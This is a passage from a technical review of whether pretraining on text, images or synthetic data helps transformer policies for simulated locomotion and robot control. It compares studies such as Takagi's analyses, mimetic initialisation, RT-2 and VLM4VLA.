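Still, LaMo's results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. Pretraining contributed about five points to LaMo's average, and some of that could depend on real text. LaMo's network is more than a hundred times larger than the one in the Markov-chain experiments, and the finished policy keeps its pretrained weights. In those experiments, fine-tuning could change every weight, so any starting point that made training easier was useful. Features learned from text may matter more when the pretrained weights stay fixed. Testing this would require pretraining a GPT-2-sized network on random symbols, freezing its weights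 and then following LaMo's training recipe.

### Pretraining on images

Pretraining on images, which are meaningful data but not text, can severely hurt performance. Reid and colleagues fine-tuned ImageGPT, a relative of GPT-2 that learned to predict an image's pixels one at a time. It had trained on roughly as many tokens as GPT-2, about ten billion. On the nine locomotion datasets, it averaged 3.7, against 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 80.1 for GPT-2. On one Walker2d dataset, some runs scored below a random policy.

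They also tested the text half of CLIP, which had learned to match captions with pictures rather than predict the next word. It averaged 76.3, only slightly above the Decision Transformer. Reid and colleagues took these results to suggest that language resembles trajectories in a way that images do not. But the random symbols in the later experiment helped, even though they have no more in common with trajectories than pictures do. The image model's score of 3.7 after up to two million steps of fine-tuning looks more like a failure of training than a lack of relevant knowledge.

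In LaMo, the same kind of network hurt performance much less. Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with ImageGPT and tested it on three Atari games, each with the full data and with a tenth of it. ImageGPT averaged 113.6, compared with 117.7 for the Decision Transformer and 165.6 for LaMo with GPT-2. It trailed the Decision Transformer because of one test, Pong with a tenth of the data, where it scored 0.7 and the Decision Transformer scored 87.1. Over the other five tests, it averaged 12 points more than the Decision Transformer.

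GPT-2 did better than ImageGPT in all six Atari tests, even though Atari gives the agent pictures and image pretraining should have had an advantage if familiar content were what mattered. Most of GPT-2's lead on Breakout could be chance, because the scores vary so widely, but on Qbert it scored 63.6 and 79.0 against ImageGPT's 22.5 and 29.5, a difference well beyond the variation between runs. This is some of the better evidence that the type of pretraining data matters in a task without words, but it compares text with images and doesn't show how random symbols would have done.

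### An earlier dispute over frozen transformers

People were debating whether training on text helps with unrelated tasks before anyone fine-tuned a language model for Hopper. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021) froze a pretrained language model's main layers and trained only a small number of other weights on tasks such as classifying images. They reported that the frozen model could match a transformer trained entirely on the new task. The title refers to the hope that a network trained on text learns general ways of computing, which it can apply to any sequence.

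*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) traced the frozen model's apparent success to untuned learning rates. With tuned rates, pretrained networks still equalled or beat those trained from scratch, but only when all their weights could change. These results support the claim that pretraining on text helps with other kinds of data, but not the claim that frozen features are enough. ChibiT later failed with frozen blocks, which fits this finding.

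The same criticism applies to the experiments with random symbols. Wang and colleagues kept the standard training settings wherever they could and did not tune CQL at all. Using the same settings for every starting point may not be a fair comparison. If pretraining on random symbols helps mainly by making optimisation smoother, a network trained from scratch might get much of the same benefit from a better learning rate.

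*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) offers a more recent parallel from forecasting. It compared language models with randomly initialised copies on time series, which are sequences of numbers. After 128 training steps, a pretrained model with LoRA on its attention layers had a forecasting error of 20.1, compared with 154.5 for its random counterpart. After 4,096 steps, pretrained and random models had similar errors. The paper concludes that pretraining sped up optimisation but did not change the final solution. Stopping the comparison at step 128 would have made pretraining on text seem essential. In the Markov-chain experiments, by contrast, the Decision Transformer did not match the network pretrained on the chain even after longer training.

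### Brackets, stacks and other procedural data

Researchers have used meaningless data as a warm-up for language models since at least 2021, and this work continued in 2025 and 2026. It doesn't involve agents, but it separates meaning from structure, because meaningless data can still be highly structured. Comparing text with noise doesn't separate the two.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained networks on sequences of brackets before training them on ordinary text. In their best version, every opening bracket has to close, but pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". To predict such a sequence, a network must track many open brackets at once. A model with a billion weights that began with these sequences needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss on text as a model that didn't, a data-saving factor of about 1.5. For a smaller model, 500 steps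 of brackets worked best, and much longer training on them hurt performance.

They also tried random strings of integers, which are much like the independent symbols that had helped the locomotion policies. Warming up on these strings made the language model worse than no warm-up. A language model has to use words from far back in the text, and random strings give it no practice at that. A Hopper policy mostly needs the current state, so it could benefit from an easier start without such practice. The difference might also come from the training settings or network size, which nobody has varied across both kinds of task.

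*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of simple algorithms, including sorting a list, removing duplicates and keeping track of a stack, where the last item added is the first to come off. In one test, a small transformer retrieved a value from a list of 30 labelled ones, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 98% after pretraining on nested brackets. The type of data mattered, since exercises that helped with retrieval did not always help with arithmetic.

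They included the control that most work on agents lacks. For each task, they took the most helpful kind of data and shuffled its sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed the rule. Pretraining on the shuffled data gave no benefit. They also shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which kept their sizes but changed their arrangement, and accuracy fell sharply. These gains therefore came from something specific the networks had learned.

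The savings carried over to real data. After a short warm-up, models needed only 55% as much text, 67% as much computer code or 86% as much mathematics to reach the same loss as models without the warm-up. These are data-saving factors of about 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. For text and code, the warm-up used 2.1 million tokens. Jiang and colleagues still found benefits in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

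This kind of data can add something that text does not. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes a model with 135 million weights that learned to simulate a stack before it learned from text. Its score on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several linked facts, rose from 38.1 to 42.0, and it made smaller gains on two similar tests. When the stack training came after the text, the model scored lower than with text alone in every setting tested. In separate experiments on two collections of text, models that began with the stack were worse at predicting words, so a model's loss on text may be a poor guide to what it can transfer.

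### What the controls leave untested

The experiments by Wang and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a small network gains any knowledge from Wikipedia that helps it make a simulated robot run or hop. They cover three or four robots, networks with fewer than a million weights, and tasks the policy has trained on. Independent replications are hard to find.

Meaningless data has been only partly tested with small datasets. Wang and colleagues pretrained on different kinds of synthetic data and then fine-tuned on fractions of each dataset, but they published the results only as curves, without the scores needed to calculate how much data pretraining on random symbols saves. On Hopper, pretraining helped LaMo most with 0.5% and 10% of the data, and nobody has tested whether pretraining on noise would help as much.

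Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on unseen tasks, in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*. They trained a transformer only on invented mathematical systems, then tested it on recordings from real robots, including an arm, a legged robot and a pair of drones. Given part of a recording, it had to predict the actions in the rest, without any change to its weights. It chose the right one of 64 possible actions 16.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing and 3.9% for a network trained on general-purpose synthetic tables.

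On the real robots, invented data from systems whose state changes smoothly over time worked as well alone as the full mixture, whereas random decision processes and one-step choices did worse. Structure that resembles physical movement therefore seems to matter, much as brackets helped with language and noise did not. But Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues measured only how well the network predicts recorded actions, and a robot can still fall over when its policy predicts most actions correctly. Their comparisons with other synthetic data and with robot data also don't show how a network pretrained on text would have done.

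The largest gap in the evidence is for tasks presented in words. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), an agent learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game, from text descriptions. It needed less experience when its language model started from pretrained weights rather than random ones. The household and BabyAI experiments with a matched control made the same comparison. None of these experiments tested a network pretrained on random symbols, brackets or shuffled text, so they can't show whether the benefit came from knowledge of words or from a generally better starting point.

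That test is worth running because the results with scrambled goals in VirtualHome suggest that the pretrained policy mainly needed to match symbols in one part of its input with the same symbols in another. A network can learn that kind of matching from lists and brackets. A GPT-2-sized network pretrained on them might do as well as GPT-2 at putting plates in fridges, even though it couldn't learn from them that a loose screw calls for a screwdriver.

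## What does pretraining change inside the network?

When fine-tuning begins, GPT-2 differs from a randomly initialized network of the same design only in the values of its weights. If GPT-2 then becomes the better policy, something about those starting values must be responsible. The three main explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | How pretraining would help | What should follow if it is right |
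|---|---|---|
| Attention | The network already has useful ways of drawing on earlier tokens. | The gain appears where the past matters. It disappears when the network receives a single step, or has no attention. |
| Optimisation | The scale and arrangement of the weights make further training faster and more reliable. | Meaningless data can help, in any architecture. A well-chosen starting point without pretraining can help too. |
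| Regularisation | The weights stay close to their starting values, so the network memorises less of a small dataset. | The gain is largest when data are scarce. A network trained from scratch fits its data better but acts worse. |

### What fine-tuning changes

Most of the direct evidence comes from *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (Takagi, 2022). Takagi fine-tuned GPT-2, ImageGPT and a randomly initialised copy of GPT-2 on the medium datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. He trained all the weights and added no extra losses, so the two GPT-2 networks differed only in their starting weights. Over two seeds, their scores were within a point of each other on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Hopper, the pretrained network scored 79.5 and the randomly initialised one 67.7.

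The analyses therefore mostly concern a gain on one dataset, and Wang and colleagues found almost no gain on that dataset when they trained a much smaller network with 20 seeds. Takagi also ran most of the analyses with a single seed, and names this and the small number of datasets as the main limitations of the work.

Takagi first measured how much each layer's output changed during fine-tuning, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose X holds a layer's outputs for 100 samples before fine-tuning and Y holds its outputs for the same samples afterwards, with each column shifted to an average of zero. Then

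$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of outputs are the same apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale, and near 0 if they have little in common.

CKA was low in nearly every layer of GPT-2. It was higher in the random network, especially in layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size and multiplies it by learned weights. Takagi concludes that GPT-2's success doesn't come from reusing the representations it had before fine-tuning.

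The weights showed the opposite pattern. Takagi compared them before and after fine-tuning, by distance and by cosine similarity, and found that GPT-2's weights had barely changed while the random network's had changed much more. The two results are compatible because each block adds its output to its input and passes on the sum, so a change in the early layers, where GPT-2's weights changed most, alters the input to all the later ones.

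The new input layers weaken the conclusion about reuse, though, because they start with random weights. The "before" outputs therefore come from GPT-2 processing random projections of Hopper's joint angles, and they are nothing like its outputs for text. We would expect low similarity to the "before" outputs if fine-tuning taught the input layers to produce vectors that GPT-2's existing features can use.

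Takagi also estimated how much information the layers hold about the task data. The mutual information between a layer's output T and the data X is

$$I(X;T) = \int p(x,t)\,\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}\,dx\,dt$$

which is zero if knowing one says nothing about the other. GPT-2's middle block had less information than the random network's about both the inputs and the recorded actions, so GPT-2 doesn't seem to do better by fitting the data more closely. This is what the regularisation explanation predicts. The medium datasets record a mediocre policy, and a network that reproduces every detail of it will be mediocre too. But the estimates are rough. Takagi obtained them by training a small network on only 100 samples, with 768 numbers in each output vector.

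### Learning from a single step

In one experiment, Takagi cut the policy's context window from 20 steps to one, so it chose each action from only the current state and return-to-go.

| Average score over two runs | GPT-2, 20 steps | Random start, 20 steps | GPT-2, one step | Random start, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 | 67.7 | 81.3 | −0.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.4 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 49.2 |
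| Walker2d | 71.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 35.6 |

In the run that Takagi discusses in the main text, GPT-2 scored 83.7 on Hopper and the random network scored −0.2, while the two scored about the same on the other robots. On Walker2d, the random network scored 69.1 in that run but averaged 35.6 over both runs, so it must have scored about 2 in the second. In total, the random network failed in three of its six runs with one step, and GPT-2 failed in none.

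Takagi suggests that GPT-2 acquired some "context-like information" from text, which makes up for the missing steps. It is hard to see how that would work, because a network can't attend to earlier steps that it doesn't receive. GPT-2 therefore can't have made up for them with a learned way of using the past.

A policy doesn't need information from earlier timesteps to do well on Hopper either. The policy in Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) receives only the current state, and it scored 68.2 on the same dataset in Wang and colleagues' experiments. GPT-2 also did well without context, although Takagi suggests that the random network failed because Hopper depends more on context than the other two robots do.

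The simplest reading is that the random network failed to train. Its score of −0.3 is an average of the best of 40 checkpoints in each run, so it performed poorly throughout training, whereas an overfitting network would normally do well for a while and then decline. This favours the optimisation explanation over the other two. However, Takagi used the same training settings for both networks, and a lower learning rate or a longer warm-up might have been enough to train the random one without pretraining.

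Takagi then tested which parts of GPT-2 help by putting one pretrained block at a time into the random network and training that network on single steps. On Hopper, each of the 12 blocks except the second made learning faster. The pattern was similar but weaker on the other robots.

Nearly any GPT-2 block works for Hopper, which suggests that the benefit comes from something the blocks have in common, such as the scale of their weights. If GPT-2 had learned a particular skill that Hopper needs, a few blocks should matter much more than the rest. Inserting a pretrained block with shuffled weights would have tested whether a shared property explains the benefit, but Takagi didn't try it.

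Even without pretraining, one layer's starting weights can affect how a whole network trains. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) studied Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use ordinary attention. An eight-layer Mamba network learned to copy sequences much faster when one layer's starting weights were set by a formula that made the layer behave roughly like attention.

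### Does GPT-2 keep its ways of attending?

Takagi's case for attention rests on one more measurement. Attention distance is the average number of positions between a token and the tokens it draws on, weighted by attention:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(i-j)$$

Here A_ij is the weight that position i puts on position j, and n is the number of positions. Over the first four epochs of single-step training (10,000 updates), the distance changed a lot in the random network but hardly changed in GPT-2, except in the second block, which hadn't helped when transplanted. Takagi infers that GPT-2 keeps a way of using context that it learned from text, and that this helps it learn the task.

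The match between the two results for the second block is suggestive but weak evidence. Takagi calculated the distances on windows of 20 steps, but the networks had trained on windows of one step. That training did not reward GPT-2 for keeping or changing its long-range attention. Its weights barely changed, so its attention would have stayed much the same whether or not it was useful.

Takagi reports using one attention head, whereas GPT-2 was pretrained with 12. If the pretrained network ran with one head, a single softmax would have combined all 12 sets of scores and scrambled the attention patterns from pretraining.

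Reid and colleagues had already compared attention in networks trained on Hopper's medium dataset with the usual context of 20 timesteps. In the early layers, both GPT-2 and the Decision Transformer trained from scratch attended mainly to positions three, six or nine places back. Each timestep takes up three positions, so states attended to earlier states and actions to earlier actions. The Decision Transformer learned this pattern from the robot data alone, so learning it doesn't require pretraining on text.

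The later layers differed more. GPT-2's middle layers attended more to earlier returns-to-go, and its last layer attended heavily to the first return-to-go in the window. The Decision Transformer's last layer spread its attention almost evenly. ImageGPT's middle layers concentrated on a single state. Reid and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 follows the target return more closely. However, they show attention maps for only one dataset and don't test whether changing the attention changes the score.

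When Reid and colleagues tripled the context window to 60 steps, the average score on the medium datasets went from 67.7 to 67.3 for ChibiT, their small network pretrained on Wikipedia, and from 61.4 to 61.2 for the Decision Transformer. This suggests that GPT-2's way of using context is not valuable on these robots, because if it were, a pretrained network should benefit from more context.

They also replaced ChibiT's pretrained position vectors, which mark the order of the inputs, with random ones. The score on Hopper fell from 82.1 to 78.4, and they conclude that position information transfers from text to control. With three seeds, that drop is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d fell by 0.3 and 1.3 points.

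The best evidence for the attention explanation is still the finding by Zhao and colleagues that some of GPT-2's heads attend almost entirely to the latest input, which suits locomotion tasks. But a network could learn to do this from much simpler data than English, such as a one-step Markov chain, where the next symbol depends only on the current one. And attention can't explain why pretraining on random data also improved CQL, whose networks don't use it.

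### Is a pretrained network easier to train?

Wang and colleagues offer smoother optimisation only as a guess to explain why unrelated data help, and they don't test it directly.

Takagi has a measurement that seems to count against it. The gradient for a training example gives the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error on that example. When the gradients for two examples point in opposite directions, improving one makes the other worse. Takagi measured this conflict, known as gradient confusion, by the lowest cosine similarity between the gradients of any two examples:

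$$\min_{i,j}\; \frac{\nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla \ell_j}{\lVert \nabla \ell_i \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \ell_j \rVert}$$

where ℓ_i is the error on example i. After one epoch, this minimum over 50 examples was lower in GPT-2 than in the random network, which by the usual interpretation means that GPT-2 was harder to train.

GPT-2 nevertheless learned faster in the single-step experiment, so gradient conflict may be a misleading measure. Once a network has learned what all the examples have in common, the remaining gradients have to cancel out, so more conflict can mean that the network is further along in learning. ImageGPT had about as much conflict as GPT-2 but learned almost nothing.

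ImageGPT's failure does look like an optimisation problem, at least in part. Takagi and Reid and colleagues both used gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient g longer than a limit c, here 0.25:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

In GPT-2 and the random network, most gradients were below the clipping limit of 0.25. In ImageGPT, nearly all of them exceeded it and were clipped to 0.25, so large and small errors produced gradients of the same length. Most of the excess came from the first layer normalisation in the first block. If that layer makes the whole gradient 100 times longer than the limit, clipping also divides the gradient of every other weight by 100.

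Takagi tested this by training ImageGPT for ten epochs without clipping. The model predicted the recorded actions much better, but its return hardly improved, so clipping explains some of the trouble but not most of it.

Wang and colleagues also compared weights before and after fine-tuning, for networks pretrained on Wikipedia and on several kinds of synthetic data. The weights of all the pretrained networks changed direction less than those of the network trained from scratch, which agrees with Takagi. But among the pretrained networks, the Wikipedia one changed least and scored worst, while the Markov-chain one changed most and scored best. Wang and colleagues infer that good pretraining leaves the weights free to change during fine-tuning, whereas Takagi had inferred almost the opposite, that the benefit comes from weights that change little.

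Neither inference is safe, because the measure depends on the size of the weights. The same update turns a large weight vector through a smaller angle than a small one. The Wikipedia network had four times as many pretraining updates as the Markov-chain network, so its weights had more time to grow and may have turned less just because they were larger.

### Good starting weights without pretraining

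A more direct test of the optimisation explanation is to copy some simple property of pretrained weights and leave out everything else. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, did this with T5-small, a language model with 60 million weights. They fine-tuned it on six tasks, including summarising news, translating computer code and predicting which chemicals react to form a given product. They expressed each result as a share of the benefit of pretraining on text:

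$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{text}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

where S is the final score from each starting point. Pretraining on random tokens, with the sole task of deleting repeats from a list, achieved 65% of the benefit on average.

They then kept only the mean and standard deviation of the entries in each of that network's weight matrices, drew new random weights with the same means and standard deviations, and fine-tuned those. This still gave 39% of the benefit of pretraining on text. The new weights can't contain learned attention patterns or any other skill, so their advantage must come from the scale of the weights.

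The scale has to be right for each part of the network, as using one standard deviation for the whole model worked much less well. The most important part was the layer normalisation just before attention. Its weights normally start at 1.0, but in the pretrained networks they were mostly below 0.4. Setting them all to 0.2, without any pretraining, raised the summarisation score from 18.9 to 28.2 and accuracy at turning requests into formal commands from 38.6% to 56.4%. It barely helped with code or chemistry. Averaged over all six tasks, this change gave 21% of the benefit of pretraining on text.

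A short calculation suggests why such a small change can matter. If g is the normalisation weight and x the normalised input, then the score between two positions is

$$(W_Q\, g x_i) \cdot (W_K\, g x_j) = g^2\,(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

With g at 0.2, all attention scores start 25 times smaller. The softmax then gives nearly equal weight to every position, so the network can learn where to attend without first unlearning a strong random bias toward some positions.

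None of these tasks involves control, but layer normalisation also stood out in Takagi's networks, in both the CKA results and ImageGPT's gradients. An experiment could test whether scale alone prevents the failures by giving a random network GPT-2's means and standard deviations and training it on single steps of Hopper. Neither Takagi nor Wang and colleagues tried this.

The arrangement of the weights can matter as well as their scale. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, noticed a simple pattern in the attention layers of pretrained image transformers, and set the starting weights of new networks to imitate it:

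$$W_Q W_K^{\top} \approx \alpha_1 Z_1 + \beta_1 I, \qquad W_V W_{\text{proj}} \approx \alpha_2 Z_2 - \beta_2 I$$

Z₁ and Z₂ are random matrices, I is the identity matrix, the α and β values set the balance between the random matrices and the identity, and W_proj is the layer that follows attention. The first product makes each position attend to positions with similar vectors. Setting the weights this way raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 86.7% to 91.4%. Copying the attention weights and position vectors from a network pretrained on over a million images gave 91.2%.

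Even when all the benefit of copied weights comes from the attention layers, it may come from a simple pattern that a one-line formula can describe. The formula helped language models less, and their pretrained weights show the pattern less clearly, often with the signs reversed.

More recent work on pretraining with artificial data finds that most of what transfers is in the attention layers. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) kept either the pretrained attention layers or the pretrained feed-forward layers, reset the rest to random values, and trained the whole network on a new task. Keeping the attention layers helped most consistently. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, reached the same conclusion for language models first trained to predict patterns on a grid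 that evolves under random rules.

In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), transferring only the attention layers of a network pretrained on brackets kept most of the benefit for predicting a chemical property. It also removed the harm caused by long pretraining. Transferring only the feed-forward layers lost most of the benefit and sometimes hurt performance.

Unlike Wu and colleagues, two studies found that preserving the scale of the pretrained weights is not enough to keep the benefit of pretraining. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) pretrained image transformers on artificial sequences and found that shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves their mean and standard deviation, eliminated the gain. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result with shuffled weights and also found that adding random noise to the weights quickly lowered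 accuracy. Their pretrained networks had sharply focused attention, but training a new network to focus its attention sharply did not reproduce the benefit.

The disagreement may be due to differences between the tasks. Retrieving one item from a long list requires precise attention, which a network can't get from the scale of its weights. Hopper doesn't require this, so scale could plausibly account for more of the gain there. Shuffling the weights of a pretrained policy before fine-tuning would show whether it does, and takes only a few lines of code.

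### Less overfitting

The regularisation explanation has some support. Reid and colleagues found that larger networks did worse when trained from scratch, which they attributed to overfitting, and Takagi's pretrained networks stayed closer to their starting weights and held less information about the data. But staying close to the starting weights only helps if those weights are good. A random network that hardly changed would still be a random policy, so regularisation can't explain the benefit without one of the other two explanations.

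Small datasets are the natural test of whether pretraining reduces the data an agent needs, and the results are not encouraging. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the extra gain from pretraining did not grow steadily as the data shrank, and GPT-2 still overfitted the tiny Kitchen dataset when all its weights were trained.

Wang and colleagues' scores are consistent with a smaller effect. Between its best evaluation and the end of training, the Markov-chain network lost 11.1 points on average, compared with 12.9 for the Wikipedia network and 14.3 for the one trained from scratch. The Markov-chain network's smaller drop accounts for about half of its final lead over the network trained from scratch. Less overfitting could explain the smaller drop, but so could smoother optimisation or less erratic scores.

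## Do larger and newer models, including those that steer robots, transfer more?

Most measurements so far come from GPT-2 or smaller models. Reid and colleagues found hints that pretrained networks improve with size. The few experiments on models with one to seven billion weights, such as CoTA-DT and Szot and colleagues' household robot, found either a modest gain from the language model or a large gain over a poorly matched control. Robotics offers more evidence because researchers there now routinely start from models with billions of weights.

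### Turning words and pictures into movements

A vision-language model is trained on text and on images paired with text, so it can caption a photograph or answer a question about it. It usually has a vision encoder, which turns an image into a series of vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors together with the vectors for words. After further training on robot recordings, it becomes a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements.

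*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced that name. It represents each movement as eight whole numbers, which cover the change in the gripper's position and rotation, how far it opens, and whether the run is over. The network predicts these numbers as it would predict words, so it keeps its original output layer. The robot data came from people operating 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months, and each recording came with an instruction.

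Brohan and colleagues trained the network in three ways and tested it with new objects, backgrounds and rooms.

| Success on unseen conditions, % | 5 billion weights | 55 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 9 | Not tested |
| Pretrained, then trained on robot data | 42 | 52 |
| Pretrained, then trained on robot and web data together | 44 | 63 |

Pretraining added 33 points to the smaller network, which has five billion weights, but the randomly initialized version is a very weak baseline. RT-1, an earlier policy with only 35 million weights and no vision-language model, scored 32 on the same tests, ten points below the pretrained network. RT-1 also uses some language pretraining, since it receives its instructions through a pretrained text encoder.

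RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time on tasks from the training data, and the largest RT-2 model 91%. RT-2's advantage was greatest when an instruction required knowledge missing from the robot data. For example, "move apple to 3" requires the robot to recognise a numeral. On a set of such instructions, RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time and RT-1 17%. However, RT-2 gained no new movements and could not fold a towel or wipe with one.

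Brohan and colleagues also suggest that particular strengths of the underlying model carry over to the robot. A version of RT-2 built on PaLM-E, which they consider better at arithmetic, scored 35% on instructions that involve sums, while the much larger version scored 25%. Each version attempted four instructions five times, so the scores represent seven successes and five, and the difference could easily be chance.

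### Changing only the starting weights

By 2026 researchers could repeat the comparison with public models. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same setup for every model. The policy receives a single camera image and an instruction, and a small new output network turns one of the model's final vectors into the next few movements. The new layers contain less than 1% of the weights, and the researchers trained all the weights on demonstrations.

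The test of random starting weights used two benchmarks, Calvin and SimplerEnv. In Calvin, a simulated arm trains in three scenes and is tested in a fourth with different colours. It receives instructions in chains of five, and the score is the average number it completes before its first failure. For SimplerEnv, the policy trains on BridgeV2, a set of recordings from a real robot arm, and then attempts four tasks in simulation, such as picking up a carrot.

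| Model | Calvin, pretrained | Calvin, random start | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma, 3 billion | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

The Calvin score exaggerates differences in skill, because one failure ends the chain. If the policy completes each task independently with probability p, the average is

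$$\text{score} = p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5$$

For the smaller Qwen model, the two scores correspond to success rates of about 60% and 91% on each task, which is still a large gain. But Zhang and colleagues checked learning rates only on pretrained models and reused them for the randomly initialized ones. RT-1's result suggests that a smaller network with its own tuning would also be a stronger baseline.

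A backbone can provide a large benefit without having learned to produce text. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a policy on a video generator with five billion weights and tested it on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks. The policy also learned to predict features of later camera frames. It succeeded in about 97.5% of trials with pretrained video weights, but in 84.4% or 71.2% with random weights in the video network, depending on which features it had to predict. The text encoder and the part that outputs movements were pretrained in every version, so the difference comes from the video weights.

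None of these experiments measures how much pretraining reduces the need for robot data, because each uses one dataset size. A comparison in Ye, Gao and colleagues' *StarVLA-α* (2026) hints at when a different kind of pretraining, on robot data, helps. The StarVLA-α policy starts from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and trains only on the target tasks, while π0.5 had already trained on a broad collection of robot data. On two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, π0.5 led by 60.2% to 50.3% when the training data contained only tidy scenes, but StarVLA-α led by 88.2% to 82.7% when the data also included randomised scenes. Earlier robot experience may matter most when task data are limited, although the two policies also have different backbones.

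### Does a better backbone make a better policy?

Zhang and colleagues tested nine pretrained models in all. For these tests, they added the ten long tasks in LIBERO, such as putting two pots on a stove, and ran 50 trials of each.

| Backbone | Calvin, tasks completed | SimplerEnv, % | LIBERO long tasks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
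| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| PaliGemma-2, 3 billion | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Kosmos-2, 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

Within the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model did best on two of the three benchmarks. Kosmos-2, the smallest and oldest of the nine models, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. SimplerEnv has only 96 trials per model, so each score has a standard error of about five points, and most of the scores are too close to distinguish. The smallest Qwen3-VL's nine-point lead on LIBERO is harder to attribute to chance.

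Zhang and colleagues also compared each policy's score with its backbone's results on question-answering tests. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO. With nine models, only the Calvin correlation is distinguishable from zero, and it depends on a judgement about missing data. PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 lack results on most of the question-answering tests, so Zhang and colleagues lowered those two models' question-answering scores to compensate.

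Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the backbone more directly by training Qwen2.5-VL on questions about robots and space before turning it into a policy. None of the seven variants produced a better policy than the original model. Training on one dataset raised the model's score on that dataset's own test by 60% but lowered the resulting policy's Calvin score from 3.86 to 3.76.

This seems to contradict RT-2, where the network with 55 billion weights did much better than the one with five billion. The tests probably explain the difference. RT-2 was tested on unfamiliar objects and symbols, which a larger model is more likely to recognise. Calvin and LIBERO mostly require precise movements toward familiar kinds of object, so extra knowledge helps little.

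### Protecting the pretrained weights

Training on robot data can also damage what the model learned from the web. To limit this, RT-2 kept web data in the training mixture, which raised scores on unseen conditions by two points for the smaller network and 11 for the larger one.

The risk of damage is greater in many newer policies because they no longer write movements as text. Generating numbers one at a time is slow, and one policy that does this needs about 750 milliseconds to plan one second of movement. Many designs therefore add an action expert, a smaller network that attends to the vision-language model's internal vectors and outputs smooth movements directly. The action expert usually starts from random weights. Ordinary training adjusts the pretrained weights to reduce the action expert's early errors, even though those errors are a poor guide to how the pretrained weights should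 change.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, blocked that route. In simplified form, their training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}}(\theta_b) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{actions}}\big(\theta_a, \text{sg}[h_b]\big)$$

where θ_b are the backbone's weights, θ_a are the action expert's weights, h_b are the internal vectors that the expert receives, and α balances the two losses. The stop-gradient operator sg passes the vectors on unchanged but prevents the action loss from altering the backbone. The backbone still learns about control, because the token loss trains it to predict a compressed version of the same movements as tokens. It also keeps training on captions and questions about images.

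They tested the method on real robots that cleared tables, folded shirts and put objects into drawers. π0, an earlier policy with the same kind of action expert but without this protection, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear tables about as well. This is a difference in training speed, not in the amount of robot data used. π0 also followed instructions less well. For example, when told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

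Freezing the backbone would protect it completely, but the frozen version scored 0% at folding shirts. Szot and colleagues had frozen LLaMA and still trained a useful household robot, but ready-made skills handled all the robot's movements. Features learned from the web may be good enough for choosing which object to fetch but not for controlling an arm.

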